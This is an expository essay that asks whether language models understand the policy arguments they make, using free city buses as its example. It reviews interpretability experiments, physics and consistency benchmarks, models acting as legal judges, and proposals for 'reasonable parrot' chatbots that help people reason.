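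| Kind | Example from the research | What it might mean in a debate about buses |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual: linking different descriptions of the same thing | A pattern inside Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures | Treating "fares" and "what passengers pay" as the same thing |
| State-of-the-world: linking facts and updating them | A small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello tracks the position of every disc | Keeping track of what this city charges and what it has promised to change |
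| Principled: finding a rule that covers many facts | A small model learned a general method for addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13 | Working out what free fares would do in a city it has never read about |

Researchers tested the first two by interfering with the models. When they made the bridge pattern much stronger than normal, Claude wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". When they changed the Othello model's record of a disc from black to white, it produced moves that would be legal on the altered board. The clock model at first memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. It started getting nearly all the new ones right only after about 10,000 passes through the examples.

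A model that has a good method doesn't always use it. Near the end of a game, the Othello model seemed to switch from tracking the board to simpler rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think it is more useful to ask which mechanism a model uses for a particular task than whether models understand in general. On this view, low agreement with human annotators shows that some older models lacked one skill, or didn't use it under those instructions. The o3 model showed a different weakness when it failed to ask the bot what it valued. Neither result shows that these models knew nothing about the topics.

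This position can excuse any failure, because a model's defenders can always say that it lacks only the particular kind of understanding the task required. To avoid this, they should say beforehand which kind a task requires and what result would count against the model. The evidence from board games and clock arithmetic is also limited because, unlike politics, they have exact rules. None of the debate experiments looked inside the models to see how they produced their arguments.

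### What the strongest models know

The evidence about models' subject knowledge has changed a great deal since most of the debate experiments. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the experts' solutions.

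Sounding convincing could not have helped GPT-6 Astra answer these questions, because the answers were numbers that nobody could guess. The model clearly knows a lot of physics.

Models this capable still sometimes fail on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions in groups of four similar ones. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar questions.

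Occasional slips could explain much of that drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will give four right answers in a row only

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 89% of the time.

Each family of questions on the exam also began with one that at least one model had got wrong, so the exam isn't a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a text debate doesn't require it. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, models had made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

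Neither result settles how well a model understands a contested policy such as free buses. Some parts of that dispute are factual, such as what happened to passenger numbers in cities that abolished fares. A model that can do research calculations in physics can probably handle those. Other parts are predictions about a city that hasn't tried free buses yet. People also disagree about values, such as whether free travel for existing passengers matters more than new routes for people who have no bus, and a model's answers to such questions can't be graded right or wrong against an answer key.

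Chandra and colleagues point out that even in physics, calculation comes late in the research, after someone has chosen a question worth asking. In their experience, current models are poor at choosing questions and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. Policy debates often depend on which question is asked. An opponent of free buses may accept every figure about fares and still think the real problem is that the last bus leaves at nine.

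Researchers could still test parts of a model's understanding. They could ask it to predict passenger numbers before a city abolishes fares, then check the prediction a year later. They could also ask it to state the case for each side of the debate over free fares, then ask that side's supporters whether it had understood them.

### Holding people to the same standard

People also argue for positions they don't hold on subjects they barely know. The participants who debated GPT-4, for example, defended randomly assigned sides. A good statement about keeping the penny is not proof that its author understands monetary policy. We usually judge people's understanding from other evidence, such as their training and how they answer follow-up questions. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct definition may not be enough, since we might not trust that a student who can state the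 quadratic formula understands it until we see the student use it a few times.

A low score may not show that a model lacks understanding, because people scored low too. Most of the students who debated under formal rules ranked below every model, and people lost most of the games in which they had to find out what the bot knew and valued. It would be odd to conclude that these people don't understand arguments or other minds. More likely, the tests were unfamiliar or measured only one skill, which could also be true for the models.

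Researchers still have good reason to test models on a wider range of tasks. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always write two lines that rhyme, but researchers can't assume the same of a model, so they have to test both skills.

### Which uses require understanding

Persuasion is enough for some uses if someone else supplies the understanding. Gorgias could help by persuading patients to accept treatment because a doctor had already chosen it. Similarly, a charity can use a chatbot to raise money if its staff choose the cause and check the facts. Persuasion is not enough when the chatbot has to find its own facts, just as it would not be enough for an orator who wanted to work as a doctor.

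Tutoring requires much more understanding than debating does. A tutor has to notice which step a student has misunderstood and mark the exercises correctly. If a model defines a concept well but misclassifies more than a quarter of the examples, its good definitions will make students less likely to suspect the mistakes.

A judge has to follow the arguments as well as know the facts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4% for legal knowledge when it could look up texts, but the examiners found "cardinal errors" in the judgments that models wrote. When another model graded the exam, its marks differed substantially from those given by humans.

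Good advice depends on the person as well as the subject. If someone asks whether to sell their car now that the buses are free, an adviser should ask a few questions about their commute before offering any arguments.

Musi and colleagues propose models that argue with people to help them reason, not to win them over. These "reasonable parrots" would follow three principles: make arguments that fit the situation, give evidence for claims, and keep the discussion open. In one example, a child asks ChatGPT how to persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone, and ChatGPT lists tactics without asking how old the child is or why they want the phone.

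The researchers then gave the same request to models that had instructions to play four characters:

- a Socratic parrot, which questions the user's starting assumptions
- a Cynical parrot, which argues against the user
- an Eclectic parrot, which offers other points of view
- an Aristotelian parrot, which points out weak reasoning and fallacies.

This time, the models asked why the child needed the phone. The child replied that all their friends had new ones and their own was a bit old. Claude 3.7's Aristotelian parrot called this an appeal to popularity.

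Musi and colleagues hope that the parrots can improve people's reasoning even when the models' own reasoning is flawed. That is plausible for the Socratic parrot, because "Why do you need it?" is a useful question whoever asks it. The Aristotelian parrot has a harder task, because it has to tell fallacies from good reasons. If the child's friends arrange everything in an app that the old phone can't run, the fact that they all have new phones is a good reason to want one. To recognize that, the parrot has to follow the argument, or at least ask another question.

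The proposal includes sample conversations but no experiment. A fair test would check whether people who practised with the parrots became better at judging new arguments on their own. Asking them whether they had learned anything wouldn't be enough, since a persuasive chatbot can make people feel well informed without teaching them much.
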